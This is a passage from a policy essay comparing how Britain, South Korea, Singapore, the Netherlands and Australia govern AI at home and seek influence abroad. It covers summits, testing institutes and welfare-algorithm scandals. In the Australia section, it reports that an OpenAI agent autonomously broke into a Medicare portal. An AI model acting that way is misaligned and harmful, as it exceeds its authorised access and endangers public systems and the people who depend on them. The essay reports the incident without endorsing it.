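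Amnesty International made a more specific complaint. In *UK*, its press release for the opening day, Damini Satija pointed out that a week earlier Sunak had promoted AI as a way to "clamp down" on benefit fraud. She said that the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, had unfairly targeted disabled people when it tried such tools before. An internal assessment that the department released in 2024 gave her claim some support. It covered software that flags claims for advance payments for investigation, and the department's analysts had found that the software selected people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that staff made the final decisions.

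Amba Kak, who runs the American research group AI Now Institute, made a similar case inside the summit. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (Kak, 2023), she told ministers and company heads that she was one of very few people there from civil society. When the companies promised to let governments test their models before release, she said the arrangement would be fragile until it became national law. She also asked what would happen to AI products already on sale.

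In June 2023, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, argued on the website Inforrm that Britain could build the credibility to lead other countries only by protecting people effectively at home. He doubted that Sunak's concern was sincere, because the government had neglected algorithmic discrimination and was trying to loosen data-protection law. He weakened his argument by claiming that experts agreed the risk of extinction was close to zero, even though Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, had just signed a statement calling that risk a global priority.

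The Bletchley summit tested Sanchez-Graells's prediction within five months. Britain had no AI law and had not changed course on data protection, yet the United States and China both signed the summit's declaration. Sanchez-Graells could answer that they signed because it required little of them, and that neither had accepted British leadership.

Defenders of the summit attribute its success to its narrow agenda. Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones": an agreement on testing, a permanent institute, a scientific report and further summits. Some Conservatives had objected to inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Ritchie and colleagues describe the result as the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations. The United States and China both have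 reason to fear an engineered pandemic, whereas a summit on surveillance would have divided them.

This defence is only partly convincing. The Bletchley Declaration also listed bias and privacy, and nobody refused to sign over them. Sunak could probably have added a session on software that sorts benefit claims, as long as he did not ask for binding duties. Such a session would have drawn attention to his own welfare department.

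### A testing institute without a law

Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that companies should not mark their own homework, but also that Britain would not "rush to regulate". His government therefore became able to test frontier models but had no legal power to demand access to them. It turned a £100 million taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind and much better funded than its American and European equivalents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute moved as fast as a start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as it had access to a model.

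In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Work on discrimination stayed with other bodies, chiefly the equality regulator, which had operated on about £17 million a year for most of the previous decade. The government had frozen the regulator's budget years before the Bletchley summit, so warnings of catastrophe can't have caused the freeze, though they may have made it easier to continue. The contrast between the two bodies therefore gives the displacement claim at most limited support.

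Labour criticised Sunak for doing too little at home, and promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election that July. Caputo and colleagues urged the government in December to act without delay, but no bill appeared. Ritchie and colleagues suggest ministers feared losing American investment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Britain had to use "statecraft" with companies that spent more on innovation than the whole British state. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, did not include an AI bill either, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

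That autumn Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said the country lacked the data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said Narayan overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from its owners, which is different from a ban on training. Copyright law also gives Britain little control over a model trained in California and sold in London.

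Two parliamentary committees wanted legislation. One of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes software that profiles prisoners in ways that affect ethnic minorities most, and tools that flag workers for discipline without good cause. British regulators can't test an AI system before its release or block it, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), and the AI Security Institute has no statutory power.

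The data-protection office was less worried, though its answer covered only privacy. It told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee apparently saw no need to choose between present harms and catastrophic risk, since it also included the development of very powerful AI, such as superintelligence, among the activities that a law might prohibit.

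The second committee, on Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, concentrated on frontier AI. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, identifies ten gaps in British policy. The government cannot require access to a model, make developers report incidents or halt a dangerous release. The committee praised the institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator.

### What influence Britain kept

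In September 2026 the Trump administration showed how easily Britain could lose its access. American officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the United States had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. That week Andy Burnham, the prime minister, was at the UN proposing that the institute play a leading role in AI safety. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. British officials did not get to examine Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

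The administration reversed its decision in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the change as a softer American line on international AI safety. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he also credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed".

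Kak warned in 2023 that companies' incentives made voluntary testing fragile. She was right that it was fragile, but this interruption came from a foreign government. A British law might not have prevented it. If Parliament banned the sale of untested models, an American company would have to choose between selling in Britain and staying on good terms with Washington, and would probably choose Washington.

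The recovery still shows that Britain had some influence. The American block had applied generally to testing bodies outside the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, but by 12 October the British institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Public accounts do not show how much the institute's skill, the alliance or the King contributed, and none of these accounts mentions how Britain governs AI already in use.

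The episode seems to have slowly made ministers keener on legal powers. Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers (IT Pro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). But Smith (2026), in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says that the government proposed a new clause for its cybersecurity bill later that month. Smith says ministers could use it to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If Smith is right and Parliament agrees, Britain would gain some of the powers that Labour promised in 2024.

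Burnham's language has also become more alarmed. In September he did not want to sound like a "doom-monger". In early December he told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Under it, governments would agree that people must stay in control of AI, that developers must be open about risks, and that independent experts must be able to check developers' work. Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help and announced another £500 million for cyber defence, testing frontier AI and protecting public services.

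He also spoke of a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI tools had made possible, and ordered a review of every department's defences. Amnesty had accused the same department of using AI unfairly, but the announcement does not mention people whom the department's own software might have harmed.

Britain can put AI at the top of the G20's agenda because it is its turn to hold the rotating presidency, whatever other members think of its laws. It also has a reputation for expertise. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that Britain was the best country to lead on global regulation, NDTV Profit reported. But American companies also have reason to prefer the leadership of a government that has imposed few rules on them. Gill wrote in 2023 that other governments had "humoured" Britain's ambitions as much as embraced them, and that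 its influence might already have peaked, a judgement the Manchester Compact will test.

### South Korea

South Korea became prominent in AI diplomacy before it had a law on AI. It hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, seven months before its parliament passed the AI Basic Act, and chaired the Security Council's debate in September 2025, four months before the law took effect. The law therefore cannot explain why other governments accepted South Korea as a host, and it could have influenced the debate only by showing what the country intended to do.

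The act covers both present harms and frontier models. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, label realistic artificial images, and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as hiring, lending and health care. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations have extra safety duties. President Biden's order used the same threshold, and officials thought no existing model had reached it when the act took effect. AI used only for defence or national security is exempt, so the act does not cover the military systems that South Korea has led international talks about.

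Some of South Korea's most convincing enforcement came before its AI Basic Act, under privacy law. In 2021 the privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab, a start-up, about 103 million won (roughly $90,000) for training a chatbot on people's private messages. In 2024, after a wave of pornographic deepfakes of schoolgirls, parliament made it a crime even to possess or watch such images. The first fines under the AI Basic Act are unlikely before 2027.

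South Korea has obtained more agreements than its size would suggest. At the Seoul summit, 16 developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to adopt frameworks for keeping frontier risks tolerable. South Korea and the Netherlands then persuaded the UN General Assembly to pass two resolutions on military AI. As host of the 2025 summit of Pacific economies (APEC), South Korea won American and Chinese support for a joint AI initiative, though the initiative dealt more with growth and skills than with danger. The Security Council debate on AI produced no resolution. Each time, hosting gave South Korea control of the agenda, and its trade with the United States and China gave both countries a reason to take part.

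### Singapore

Singapore has no general AI law. It has passed narrower ones, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates, but relies mainly on voluntary guidance and testing. In 2022 the government released AI Verify, free software that companies can use to test a system against principles such as fairness and robustness. They can show the results to customers. Singapore later added a tool for testing language models. Companies normally run the tests themselves, and a poor result brings no penalty.

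RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) describes how Singapore uses this expertise abroad. Singapore and Rwanda published a collection of AI strategies for members of the Forum of Small States, a group at the UN. Singapore also convened the researchers behind the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of priorities for AI safety research that American and Chinese scientists helped write. American and Chinese technology companies both operate in Singapore, and the government avoids choosing between the two countries.

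RSIS belongs to a university in Singapore, and its article lists activities without testing whether they changed what other governments do. Better evidence comes from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, whose ten members endorsed a guide to AI governance in 2024 that closely follows Singapore's own framework. The guide is voluntary, but the endorsement shows that neighbouring governments were willing to adopt Singapore's approach even though Singapore does not enforce it with fines. They may have trusted Singapore's expertise or wanted to save themselves work.

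Singapore was one of the countries for which the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in November 2026. Its neutrality and reputation for careful testing evidently did not exempt it.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch government's record includes one of the worst known cases of harm by an automated system. From 2013 the tax authority used software that scored childcare benefit claims by risk of error or fraud and treated foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials reviewed high-scoring claims but could not see what had caused the scores. They could stop payments, and under harsh rules a parent might have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, including many whom the software had not selected. Some victims lost their homes or jobs.

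Journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal over several years. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the whole cabinet resigned a month later. The government promised each victim at least €30,000. The data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, and ministers set up a public register of the algorithms that government bodies use. But Amnesty said in November 2023 that victims were still waiting for justice. In 2024 another agency had to compensate thousands of students because its fraud checks had also discriminated.

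The scandal did little visible damage to the Netherlands' position abroad. In February 2023, two years after the cabinet resigned, the Dutch government held the first summit on responsible military AI and won wide support there. One of the Dutch hosts, Foreign Minister Wopke Hoekstra, had been finance minister in the cabinet that resigned. Mark Rutte, who led that cabinet, was prime minister again and became secretary-general of NATO in 2024. Other governments either did not know about the scandal or did not think it disqualified the Dutch from discussing weapons.

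But it was relevant to the summit's subject. Governments promise human control of military AI, and the scandal is evidence that having a human approve each decision is not enough. An official who sees only a high score cannot properly judge whether a family has cheated, just as a soldier who sees only a recommended target cannot properly judge whether to fire.

### Australia

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to demand money from people who had claimed welfare benefits. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits only in the second half, when she had no income. The software would assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and she would receive a demand for repayment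 unless she could prove otherwise. The software used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but the failures of oversight would be the same with more advanced software.

The government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people. It later repaid about A$750 million, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. None of this led to a general AI law. The government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, then dropped the plan in December 2025 in favour of existing law and a new AI safety institute.

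In September 2026, while in New York for the UN General Assembly, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Business Standard described the breach as one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency on its own.

Narayan cited the Australian breach in his October speech, saying that a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable". Britain had its own worries by then, so he might have announced the same plans without that example. Albanese had given governments a real case to discuss alongside forecasts of lost control, but it didn't change the American position.

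### Does admitting a failure add authority?

An admission is good evidence of a government's honesty only if a less honest government would have kept quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of honest governments and 15% of dishonest ones would reveal a hidden failure. Revealing it then quadruples the odds that a government is honest. Once journalists have proved the failure, perhaps 95% of honest governments and 80% of dishonest ones would admit it, so an admission raises the odds by less than a fifth. The Dutch and Australian admissions about welfare were of this second kind. The Dutch government admitted its failure after years of press reports and parliamentary questions, and the Australian government conceded that its method was unlawful only when a claimant took it to court.

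Who is to blame also matters. Albanese's government set up the royal commission into Robodebt after winning power from the parties that had run the scheme, so the inquiry mostly embarrassed its opponents. The Medicare breach happened while Albanese was in office, but an American company's software had caused it. When he disclosed it, he admitted to weak defences but also presented Australia as a victim. That may have made him more persuasive about the danger, but it is weak evidence of whether he would regulate an Australian developer.

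The payments that follow an admission are more persuasive than the admission itself. An insincere government would try hard to avoid repaying hundreds of millions of dollars, so one that has repaid them is more credible, even if a court pushed it to settle. It has also learned in detail how an automated system can go wrong without anyone stopping it. The Dutch register of algorithms and the findings of the Australian royal commission are useful to other countries, whatever they think of either government's motives.

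Admitted failures do not seem to have reduced either government's influence. There is less evidence that they increased it, and neither government has made its welfare scandal central to its case abroad. Foreign diplomats might give more weight to a warning about AI from a minister who explained what her own country got wrong and what it cost to fix, but almost no government has tried this so far.

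### The five countries compared

| Country | Record at home | Technical capacity | What it asked for abroad | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Existing laws; promised AI bill not introduced; concerns about welfare software | Very strong testing institute | Testing of frontier models; common global standards | Bletchley text; a series of summits; access to models, lost and regained |
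| South Korea | General AI law, with fines on hold; earlier privacy fine | Strong AI and chip industries; safety institute | Shared rules on civilian and military AI | Company promises; two UN resolutions with the Netherlands |
| Singapore | Narrow laws; voluntary testing | Strong testing tools | Compatible rules; a voice for small states | Regional guide based on its framework; joint research priorities |
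| Netherlands | Grave failure; compensation, fines and a public register; EU law | Strong research and chip-equipment industry | Responsible military AI | A new series of summits; two UN resolutions with South Korea |
| Australia | Grave failure; large repayments; general AI safeguards dropped | New safety institute | Attention to harms and incidents | Wide notice of the Medicare breach; no new agreement |

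These countries' results abroad don't match their records at home. Britain obtained the best-known text and Singapore shaped its region's guide, though neither had an AI law. Australia has paid more compensation than most countries but has achieved the least in agreements abroad. Technical capacity and skill in bringing rivals together match the results better. A country with a similar scandal might have suffered more abroad if it were poorer or lacked friendly relations with the United States.

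Most of what the five obtained was also voluntary, so foreign governments had little need to ask whether they could trust the country proposing it. Trust would matter more if Britain asked the G20 to let its institute's staff inspect other countries' laboratories. A government might then want to know whether Britain had accepted similar inspections and what it had done when its own systems harmed people.
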